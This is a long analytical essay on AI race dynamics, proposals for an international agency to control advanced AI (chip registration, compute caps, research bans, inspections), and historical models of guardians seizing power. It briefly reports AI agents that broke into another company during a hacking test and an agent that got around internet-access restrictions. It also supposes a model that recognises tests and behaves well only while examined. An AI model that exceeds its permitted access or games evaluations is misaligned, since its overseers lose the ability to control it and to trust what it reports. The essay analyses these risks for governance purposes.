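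Since April 2025, OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has included a clause that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause resembles the players' behaviour in the experiment, because each side's caution depends on the other's last move.

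OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, which is harder to reconcile with the more pessimistic models of competition. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports a broader pause covering the company's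 most capable models.

The median leading model stays on top for about seven weeks, so a two-week pause takes up more than a quarter of a typical lead. Armstrong's model, read strictly, would not predict these pauses, because it leaves close rivals almost no room for caution. Fudenberg and Koh's models fit better, because a company that has just watched its agents attack another firm has good reason to think the danger to itself is high. But the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and most of them were partial or short, so they don't show whether either company would give up its lead for a year because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

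Company leaders have also said they want to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and he answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but, according to Fudenberg and Koh, added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon supported him. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, signed by more than 1,300 computer scientists, urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

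These statements are hard to judge because a company that would use the others' pause to get ahead has as much reason to make them as a company that would really stop. Commitments that require a company to give something up are better evidence. ANI's September 2026 report on the response to the essay describes three steps that Amodei proposed: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it, but neither company committed to slowing down alone.

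### Playing out the race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game in which players represent governments and AI companies competing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. An independent expert questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen.

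The games' facilitators recalled that companies generally ended up in a race, and that they stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Companies usually cooperated only when governments forced them to, through nationalisation or public-private partnerships. Deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down, and theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc seemed about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its AI.

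This is weak evidence that races make people careless. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, the findings are the facilitators' impressions, and players lose nothing when the simulated world ends. The broken agreements are somewhat more informative, since players who had promised to slow down could have done so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came away more worried about war between states and more accepting of a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. In Armstrong's terms, such a guarantee lowers e, because it makes losing more bearable and so gives a team less reason to take risks.

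### Whether a race requires a controller

If competition makes developers less careful, giving one body authority over all of them would be a solution, but common rules might be enough. Suppose a law holds the leader to complete safety. A follower that ignores the law gets almost 1 − D by overtaking and 1 − e by letting the leader succeed, so it will overtake only if D is less than e. Followers further behind have no reason to try. The law therefore needs to cover only developers near the frontier, a weaker requirement than the five-step argument's controller that nobody can escape.

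How much competition reduces developers' care depends on the enmity between them. A developer that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster will keep racing unless it is very far behind. A leader that obeys the law also moves more slowly, so stragglers will keep getting close enough to compete. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on AGI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Such people may reach AGI first because they don't slow down. Voluntary promises, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, don't bind anyone who chooses not to sign.

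A wider lead could also reduce the danger, and in Armstrong's model a lead of at least e removes it entirely. But a leader that widens its lead by going faster loses some of this benefit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that AI systems can help with safety research, and that if developers replace each generation of AI twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use it. A wide lead may also frighten the follower into taking more risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a moderately hostile follower does not deploy a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of that work, a larger gap between very hostile states makes the race riskier.

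A government could try to secure a wide lead by merging its companies into a national project, which would also end the race among them. The objection is that foreign governments would respond. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing other states to superintelligence defeats itself. That case assumes that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, they argue, a race raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI, and it undermines liberal democracy at home. A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack first or to take more risks to catch up.

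The formula shows when this objection holds. Suppose a country's leading company is 0.2 ahead of its closest rival, which is foreign, and e = 0.5. The risk is 60 percent. If a national project convinces the rival that losing would mean subjugation, e rises to 1 and the risk rises to 80 percent. But if there was also a domestic rival only 0.05 behind, the risk was already 90 percent, and a merger that removed this rival would reduce it to 80 percent even though it alarmed the foreign rival. So a national project could make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the most dangerous rival is at home or abroad. A national inspecting agency would give foreign states much less cause for alarm.

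Katzke and Futerman think states could cooperate instead, because they face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing while the other holds back, so neither can rely on a promise. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers that both hold back, and races only if it expects the other to. Which dilemma applies to superintelligence depends on how dangerous racing is and how much a government likes the status quo. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models whether self-interest could lead states to a moratorium, and puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15 percent. If a government values certain victory at 1 and catastrophe at 0, racing alone is worth 0.85 to it, so it would prefer mutual restraint only if it valued that at more than 0.85. A government content with its place in the world might prefer restraint, but an ambitious one,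 or one that thinks the risk is 1 percent, would not.

In a trust dilemma, the parties need to know what the others are doing, and providing that information takes less power than controlling them. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, the threat that rivals will start racing again can be enough to enforce restraint, so a body that could monitor every leading project and report quickly might not need the power to stop any of them. It would have to see unreleased models, though, and its members would have to believe its reports. It would also fail wherever developers think the danger to themselves is small, because the companies in these models count only their own lost profits. If most of the harm would fall on other people, they may race even when they can see each other perfectly, and somebody would have to force them to slow down.

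## The powers an agency would need to control advanced AI

An agency that had to force developers to slow down might need several different powers. The table lists seven, in rough order of intrusiveness.

| Power | What the agency could do | Who would feel it |
|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Know who owns AI chips and follow new ones from the factory | Chipmakers and owners of large clusters |
| Inspect data centres | Enter buildings, install meters and cameras, find out what the chips are doing | Data centre operators, and their customers if inspectors can see customers' data |
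| License training runs | Approve, pause or refuse training above a certain size | AI developers |
| Test models | Demand access to a model and stop its use | Developers and anyone who relies on the model |
| Forbid research | Stop people from pursuing, publishing or teaching certain ideas | Researchers, universities and publishers |
| Punish states that refuse | Organise sanctions, sabotage or military force | Whole populations |
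| Monopolise development | Build the most advanced AI and decide who benefits | Everyone |

The powers listed up to and including model testing apply to an industry. The rest apply to society at large, since a research ban limits what people may say and sanctions can impoverish people who have never used AI. But once society depends on AI, the powers over the industry also give the agency power over society.

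### From chip registers to air strikes

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe in detail how most of these powers would work. They are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. A technical body would run the system day to day, under a council that at first would consist of those two countries.

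Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect some university laboratories but very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

The chip rules would be much harsher for countries outside the coalition. Members could not sell them any advanced chip without the technical body's authorisation, and the draft counts every chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced, including the processors in modern phones. A rule written to control AI would therefore give the coalition power over much of a non-member's economy.

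Inspectors would have continuous access to the declared facilities. The draft also allows for chips that the council could switch off remotely if it could not verify what they were doing. Today a shutdown would inconvenience AI companies and their customers. If a country's hospitals, banks and power grids came to run on those chips, whoever controlled the switch could shut down those services too.

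Training runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data, use only approved techniques and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anything larger would be illegal, apart from exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. The 10^24 limit is low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The technical body could also test models, pause a run if the model showed worrying abilities and ask for copies of the model during training.

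The coalition would have no army, so its members would punish violations themselves, an arrangement the MIRI Technical Governance Team has compared to a defensive military coalition. Members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets and visa bans, and as a last resort they could sabotage or bomb the facilities. The draft requires such attacks to be necessary and proportionate, and forbids using them to annex territory or change a regime. But it also presumes that any unauthorised training run above the limits aims at superintelligence. A country that trained a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3 could therefore give others grounds for an attack.

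### A monopoly or a coalition

An earlier proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), centers on a monopoly, which the MIRI draft does not include. One international institution would be the only place in the world where anyone could develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies block every other training run above 10^24 FLOP, and would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join. MAGIC's staff would work in one of the most secure facilities in the world and face prison for leaking its secrets.

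The Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) proposed by Hausenloy and colleagues would build AI systems itself and share the benefits among its members. It would start with systems for particular scientific problems and move on to general ones if the early ones proved safe. If its systems eventually did much of the world's work, its rules for sharing the benefits would amount to an economic policy for the world. Hausenloy and colleagues did not discuss whether governments could be persuaded to agree to any of this.

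In *Taking control*, a paper for the British AI summit of 2023, Miotti (2025) added a "kill switch" that would let regulators halt training or withdraw a model in an emergency. He wanted them to practise using it in regular drills. A draft treaty from the same period, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, kept the ban at 10^24 FLOP but started regulation at 10^21, a tenth of the MIRI agreement's monitoring threshold.

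In 2024, ControlAI, the campaign group where Miotti works, published *A Narrow Path*, a broader plan to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. It proposes national laws and institutions first, then international ones meant to survive rivalry between states. The plan includes international institutions because, it argues, one country imposing the rules on everyone else would bring its own dangers.

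MIRI has moved away from a strong central agency. Its earlier *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would have created an International Superintelligence Agency with a 15-member council. In the November 2025 version, the technical body mainly coordinates, and the American and Chinese governments do much of the checking with their own intelligence services. This makes the agency itself less likely to become dominant, but it leaves most of the power with the two states it depends on.

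Newer proposals would slow AI down instead of halting it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with five others in July. They want to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, so that society has time to prepare. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo suggested starting with American rules and then inviting China to match them. One such rule might require companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 percent for research. An agency could enforce this without evaluating any model if it could tell the two uses apart.

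### Why the work grows every year

Limits on compute weaken as developers learn to build equally capable systems with less of it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, it takes log F / log g years to fall by a factor of F. For example, a system that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^24, a 100-fold reduction, after log 100 / log g years.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running efficiently would need two years to perform 10^24 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations would therefore need about 3,200 H100s for a year. After a hundredfold fall in the compute needed, 32 would be enough. The table also shows how long it would take before someone could train the same system in a year on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could escape monitoring under the MIRI draft, or on one home computer with a tenth of an H100's power.

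| Yearly fall (g) | Needs 10^24 FLOP after | Trainable on 16 H100s after | Trainable on a home computer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 4.8 years | 9.4 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 3.0 years | 5.8 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |

The home-computer figures are the least reliable. They leave out memory limits and depend on a trend observed in data centres holding at a much smaller scale.

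Scher and colleagues take g = 3 from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which studied how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved roughly every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to 14 months. Halving every five months is a 5.3-fold fall per year, so g = 6 is slightly beyond the fast end of that range.

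The figure of 60 comes from a quick analysis that Scher posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. He looked at newer models, scored them on tests of ability and included the training that follows the initial text prediction. He estimated that the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls roughly 16- to 60-fold each year. It falls faster than the computing power needed to reach a new capability first, because followers can copy what leaders had to discover.

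A controller should worry mainly about how much compute it takes to catch up, because its job is to stop anyone from repeating a dangerous success. But a halt would lower g by removing the new leaders that followers learn from and preventing the large experiments that help researchers find better methods. An average g can also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An agency that had planned for g = 3 would have seen almost two years of expected decline happen at once.

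An agency that sets a lower compute threshold has to monitor more parties. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute to train a leading model. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 above 10^24. These counts cover only known models, and one company may have trained several, but they show that even a tenfold drop in the threshold brings in many more models. If the threshold were 16 H100s, the agency would be monitoring university laboratories.

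Smaller clusters are also easier to hide. A data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to detect from its size and power use, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. The hundredfold fall from 3,200 chips to 32 would therefore turn a dangerous project that governments might well detect into one they would probably miss.

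Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the cap over time. At g = 3, a cap of 10^24 operations would have to fall to 10^22 in 4.2 years to keep the same protection. Sixteen H100s can perform 10^22 operations in about a week.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. We cannot put a ball back. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless we leave what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's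 motives vary so widely that almost any act will have somebody who wants to do it.

His main example is "easy nukes". Splitting the atom turned out to require rare materials and large factories, but he imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to, about 8,000 people today could each destroy a city. Punishing them afterwards would be useless, banning the materials would be hopeless, and persuading everyone to be peaceful would fail if even a few refused. The police would have to catch nearly all the would-be attackers before they acted.

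This is why Bostrom considers universal surveillance. In his illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for signs of forbidden activity, and human officers review suspicious cases. He doesn't recommend building this now, and he warns that such a system could support a tyranny. He claims only that if we draw that kind of black ball, a civilisation without very effective preventive policing will probably not survive.

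Bostrom's term "easy nuke" describes a technology that would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. Advanced AI does not fit that description as long as building it takes thousands of specialised chips, because an agency can monitor the chips instead of the whole population. That distinction weakens each year as the compute required falls. Bostrom also described a danger in which a few powerful states have strong incentives to use a destructive technology. The current AI race is closer to this second case, which calls for global governance but not for monitoring everyone.

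The best reason to doubt that AI will eventually require universal surveillance is that defences may improve too. By the time a home computer can train today's most dangerous model, governments and companies may have spent years using much stronger models to repair software and detect new diseases. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, perhaps biological ones, may remain much cheaper than any defence, and that attackers may get a head start even where defenders eventually win. They are right that one such attack could be enough for a catastrophe. But both arguments concern misuse by people. If the danger is a superintelligence that nobody can control, stronger models cannot be used for defence until somebody learns to control them.

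### Restricting research

A less demanding way to avoid mass surveillance is to restrict research so that the threshold falls more slowly. If restrictions reduced g from 3 to 1.5, the hundredfold fall would take 11.4 years instead of 4.2, and the home computer would become dangerous after about 26 years instead of nine.

Scher and colleagues reluctantly propose restricting some AI research. They worry about steady improvements, sudden jumps, and the possibility that someone will find a way to build AI without many chips. Their draft would restrict work on making general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered computers, and on better AI chips. Members could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. AI research for particular purposes, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

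Scher and colleagues estimate that perhaps hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI and that about 5,000 work on it at the top companies. Groups this small could be interviewed by officials, and governments could track their employment. The draft would also place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. But some 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

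The power to ban research would give an agency much more control over society than the power to keep a register of chips. American law has long treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government, and courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. But nuclear weapons design was always a small field, and much of it began in secret, while AI research is taught in universities all over the world. An agency that decides which AI improvements count as dangerous would have a say over what a large profession may discuss.

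Scher and colleagues respond to the charge that their proposed ban is authoritarian by arguing that, without it, superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear research. The comparison is persuasive if one expects superintelligence soon and expects the ban to work. It is much less persuasive if a milder form of control would prevent most of the same danger. And if the ban failed, people could end up with both the surveillance and the superintelligence.

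Restricting human researchers also may not be enough if AI can do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence much just by running. This let the researchers concentrate on training and leave the use of existing models mostly alone. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote most of the company's code and often chose better next steps in research than its staff did. This doesn't show that a model could replace a research team, but it makes the assumption about existing models less safe than it was.

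If it fails, inspectors would have to know what people were asking their AI systems to do. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive. An alternative is to limit how much AI anyone can run, whatever its purpose. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI, enforced partly by security features in the chips. That would protect privacy better than reading people's requests, but it would also slow harmless work.

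### What inspectors could check

An agency could limit and detect the training of new AI models without monitoring the general public. With current methods, chips that train a model together have to exchange data much faster than chips that are answering users' questions. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between chips so that the chips can run existing models but cannot efficiently train new ones. They could also ask the operator to declare what work its chips have done, then check a sample of that work by rerunning it and comparing the results. Meters that record power, heat and network traffic could expose undeclared work.

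In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues found that states could eventually check compliance through six largely independent approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. A cheat would have to defeat several at once. But the review only covers AI work that uses thousands of high-end chips. Much of the technology also still has to be built and tested against determined attackers. Baker and colleagues warn that the methods need safeguards against abuse and the concentration of power.

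Chips that can report reliably on themselves would reduce the need for on-site inspectors. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that designs able to resist a government cheating in secret are two to five years away, and they think engineers could then retrofit existing chips in another one or two years. Until then, someone must know where the chips are, because an owner who has hidden a cluster can refuse to install the software that would report it.

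To find hidden clusters, governments would combine sales records, electricity data, satellite images, informants and spying. The draft allows up to 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But the council must unanimously approve each one, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to find the other's hidden clusters.

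Inspectors can verify a good deal about large, declared data centres without broad surveillance, but much less about small clusters and even less about ideas.

### Judging a system smarter than its inspectors

Under a complete halt, inspectors count chips and operations and compare training code with a list of approved techniques. They never have to assess a superhuman system. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's abilities instead of the compute used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. A compute limit is cruder, but ordinary engineers can enforce it.

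Under any plan that lets AI advance slowly, inspectors must eventually decide whether a system more capable than they are is safe. Miotti would require developers to prove that it is. This helps if checking an argument is much easier than constructing it, as it usually is with a mathematical proof. But nobody can currently prove that a large neural network is safe. The evidence would be mostly test results, and a system smarter than its examiners might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

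The inspectors would want AI to help them. They could borrow it from the developers, but their judgements would then depend on the companies they regulate. They could use older models that have earned some trust, but this works only while the gap in capability between old and new models stays small. Or they could build their own, which would make the agency an AI developer itself. Using one company's model to examine another's would reduce the dependence on any single developer, but models trained in similar ways may share the same faults.

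An inspecting agency could also acquire advanced AI without building any. The MIRI draft lets the technical body demand copies of the models it monitors, including the final model. This matters little for now with models trained on less than 10^24 FLOP. But if an agency with the same right licensed the most advanced systems, it would collect the weights of every leading model in the world, and with enough compute it could run them all. The agency's designers could avoid this by having inspectors test models on the developer's premises under supervision. The draft already allows on-site review of training data.

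Even a complete halt might only postpone the choice between inspecting and building. Scher and colleagues' possible conditions for lifting their restrictions include creating a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution. The agency that had spent decades keeping everyone else from building superintelligence would be an obvious candidate to run it.

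## When a guardian strong enough to protect is strong enough to rule

An agency that could search data centres, stop training runs and call in air strikes could do great harm to the people it was meant to protect, though it wouldn't necessarily do so. States and armies pose the same problem. *The Economic Role of Political Institutions* (Weingast 1995) argues that a government strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to confiscate its citizens' wealth. Yet some governments have protected property for centuries.

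Weingast argues that some strong governments do not confiscate their citizens' wealth because their institutions commit them to limits that people believe they will keep. He mainly credits federalism, which he finds in 18th-century England as well as in the United States. If local governments make most of the economic rules, owners can move their money and business away from one that confiscates. This works only if owners have somewhere else to go, which they would not have under a worldwide AI controller.

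### When obedience pays

Suppose a guardian, such as a general or the head of an AI agency, is considering a takeover. The attempt succeeds with probability p. Success brings a prize R, and failure brings a penalty F. On average the attempt is worth pR − (1 − p)F, so the guardian will obey if obedience is worth at least that much. The invented numbers below illustrate how the reward needed for obedience changes.

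| Chance of success (p) | Prize (R) | Penalty (F) | Obedience must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 85 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 500 | 40 |

Penalties do little to deter a guardian that expects to win. If its chance of winning is 90%, a government would have to make the penalty ten times as severe to match the effect of halving the value of ruling, and if it is certain to win, no penalty makes any difference. An outside enemy could roughly halve the value of ruling if the new ruler would have only an even chance of surviving that enemy.

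AI would change all three quantities. A building agency that alone held superhuman AI might have a p close to 1, especially if it no longer needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. An inspecting agency would be in the opposite position, because the companies and governments around it would have better AI.

The prize would probably grow, partly because power might last longer. A ruler who faces a one-in-five chance of overthrow each year can expect to last about five years. If AI surveillance cut that chance to one in fifty, the ruler could expect to last about fifty. But if AI made everyone rich, the agency's staff would already live well and might gain little by ruling. The effect on F is harder to guess. AI could help a government catch plotters, but someone must still be able to punish them, and it isn't obvious who would punish the leaders of an international agency.

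### Whether an outside threat keeps guards loyal

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) argue in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that a serious external threat makes ruling less attractive to a general, because whoever overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies. They say the traditional view overlooks this effect. On that view, external threats make coups more likely because a frightened ruler builds a stronger army.

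In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler picks a general and decides how many resources to give him. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and then whoever is in charge faces an outside threat. The general's strength, S, is his competence times his resources. The ruler's own defences have strength 1, and the size of the threat is T. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), and the general's army defeats the threat with probability S/(S + T). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, and losing to the ruler or the threat is worth 0. In their graphs, loyal service is worth 0.25, and attempting a coup lowers the general's payoff by 0.3 whether he wins or loses.

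Take a general of strength 4, whose coup would succeed 80 percent of the time:

- If the threat is also 4, his army survives it half the time. A coup is worth 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.10 to him and loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, so he stays loyal.
- If the threat is only 1, his army survives it 80 percent of the time. A coup is now worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 and loyalty only 0.20, so he attempts the coup.

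A ruler who knows the threat is 1 can prevent this by keeping the general weaker. If she weighed only the threat and the cost of an army, she would choose a strength of 3, but she stops at about 2.2, the most she can allow without provoking a coup. This lowers her chance of surviving the threat from 75 to 69 percent. In the model, coups never happen as long as both sides know how large the threat is.

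In McMahon and Slantchev's model, coups happen when the general knows more than the ruler about the threat his army must face. If the ruler is almost sure that the threat has a strength of 4, she gives the general an army of nearly that strength, and he overthrows her if the threat turns out to be only 1. If she is almost sure that the threat is 1 and it turns out to be 4, the general stays loyal, but his army has only a 35 percent chance of defeating it. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger of a coup comes from uncertainty about the threat, not from its size.

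An AI agency would have this kind of private knowledge, since it would test models that legislators never see. A legislature that feared an imminent catastrophe might grant the agency emergency powers even though the agency's staff knew the danger was modest. Independent experts with the same access could narrow the gap between what the agency knows and what the legislature knows.

The model gives less reason to trust a guardian far stronger than its government. With the same values, a general of strength 4 stays loyal if the threat is at least 3.3, but a general of strength 20 stays loyal only if it is at least 27. An agency that was the only holder of superintelligence would probably face no outside threat larger than itself. However, a guardian of any strength stays loyal if, for that guardian, the value of loyal service plus the cost of a coup is at least the value of ruling. This is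 the clearest reason why a guardian able to dominate need not do so.

### Promises to the guards

Paying guards well only helps if they expect the pay to continue. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes*, model a government that knows a strong army may later overthrow it. If the government can credibly promise high future wages, it can keep a strong army. If it can't, as when groups in society fight bitterly over public spending, it keeps the army smaller than defence requires. McMahon and Slantchev object that this model can't explain why coups happen, because the government always avoids them by keeping the army weak. Their own model gives the same result until they add information that only the general has.

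*A Theory of Military Dictatorships* (Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni, 2010) models how coups can happen because soldiers expect the government to break its promises. A rich elite wants to avoid democracy because a democratic majority would tax it. The elite can accept democracy, build an army to repress the citizens and pay the soldiers enough to stay loyal, or build the army but pay them less and risk a coup. If democracy arrives anyway, the new government inherits an army built for repression, which it will cut back as soon as it can. The soldiers know this, so they don't believe promises of future pay, and what the government can pay immediately may not be enough to prevent a coup.

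In this theory too, a foreign threat makes a coup against a new democracy less likely, but for a different reason. The government needs the army for defence, so the soldiers believe it will go on paying them. If the threat has a one-in-two chance of disappearing each year, they can expect about two more years of good pay, or about ten if the chance is one in ten. McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the government's promise of continued pay was ever so hard to believe. They argue that no government can disband an army overnight, so fear of a coup should itself keep wages high.

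Both theories suggest that a guardian may be most dangerous just after it has succeeded. McMahon and Slantchev's model ends with the battle against the threat, but they point out that a sudden victory would leave a ruler with a strong army and nothing to keep it loyal. In the theory of Acemoglu and colleagues, victory also removes the reason to keep paying the soldiers. An agency that made superintelligence safe would likewise have great power and no further purpose. A law closing the agency after the emergency would formally limit its power but would also give its leaders a reason to resist. Their reason would be weaker than a soldier's, because good AI researchers could easily find other jobs.

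Acemoglu and colleagues also find that natural resources make new democracies more vulnerable to coups, because whoever takes power gets the income. They mention Nigeria, where military rule returned in 1983, after the rises in oil prices, and where a coup in 1993 interrupted another transition to democracy. A national AI system that produced much of a country's income would be a similar but larger prize.

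Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, gives a reason to think outside threats may do less to keep guards loyal. Guards can betray a ruler without a coup, by standing aside when someone else attacks. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to risk themselves for the old one. Paine argues that only a radical movement that endangers the whole elite, including officers, makes a competent army loyal. An uncontrollable superintelligence would pose that kind of threat, because it would endanger the agency's staff as much as anyone. A foreign government about to win the AI race might not, since it would have good reason to offer them jobs.

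There is some evidence that armies tend to be more loyal when threats are greater. McMahon and Slantchev cite Piplani and Talmadge, who found that coups are less likely during wars, and Arbatli and Arbatli, who found the same for international crises. But an army at the front may have less opportunity to seize the capital, so these findings don't show that any of the models has the right explanation.

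### Guards who took power and guards who did not

Soldiers have often overthrown governments. In the most widely used dataset, the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne count 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. McMahon and Slantchev, using another dataset covering 1919 to 2004, count 260 coups, nearly 9 percent of all changes of leader. Coups removed more than two thirds of the dictators who lost power unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2002.

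Coup plotters wait for a good moment, so we can't infer from their success rate how often a typical army would win. The number of attempts is more useful. It averaged seven or eight a year while the number of countries grew from about 80 to more than 190, so in a typical year more than nine in ten countries had no attempt. Many of those countries had armies that could have taken the capital, so the power to rule is much more common than attempts to use it. However, coups often fail because other units refuse to join, and copies of one AI system might all behave alike, so the usual failure rate may not carry over to AI.

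The guards most famous for taking power are the Praetorians of Rome and the Mamluks of Egypt. In 193 the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Pertinax, who had tried to restore discipline, and sold the throne to the highest bidder, Didius Julianus. No other force in the city could stop them, but there were larger armies on the frontiers. The Praetorians could not protect Julianus from Septimius Severus, who marched one of those armies to Rome, replaced him as emperor after about two months and dismissed the guard.

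The Mamluks were enslaved soldiers whom Egypt's sultans bought as boys and trained for war. In 1250, shortly after defeating a crusade led by the king of France, they killed the new sultan, Turanshah, who was promoting his own followers over them. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until 1517. In 1260 Sultan Qutuz, himself a Mamluk, defeated the Mongols, and his own commanders murdered him on the way home. Both killings came soon after a victory, as the two theories would predict, although two cases from one country prove little. Turanshah had also made obedience less rewarding when his guards were strongest.

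Lavrentiy Beria is a closer parallel to the head of an AI controller. After Stalin's death in March 1953, he ran the Soviet security police and also supervised the country's nuclear weapons programme. His colleagues feared that he would seize power, so they had army officers arrest him in June, and he was executed in December. The Soviet Union had no free press or independent courts to restrain him, but it had an army he didn't command.

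Several powerful armies have never seized power. The American army has obeyed civilians even in wars that made it enormous. McMahon and Slantchev suggest that very large and complicated armies, such as those of the Soviet Union, China and North Korea, may be hard to organise for a coup, though they think such cases are exceptional. The ruling party in each of these countries also kept its own people inside the army to watch the officers. Costa Rica instead disbanded its army in 1949. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast its stable democracy with Guatemala and El Salvador, where armies that the elite had built for repression grew strong enough to seize power.

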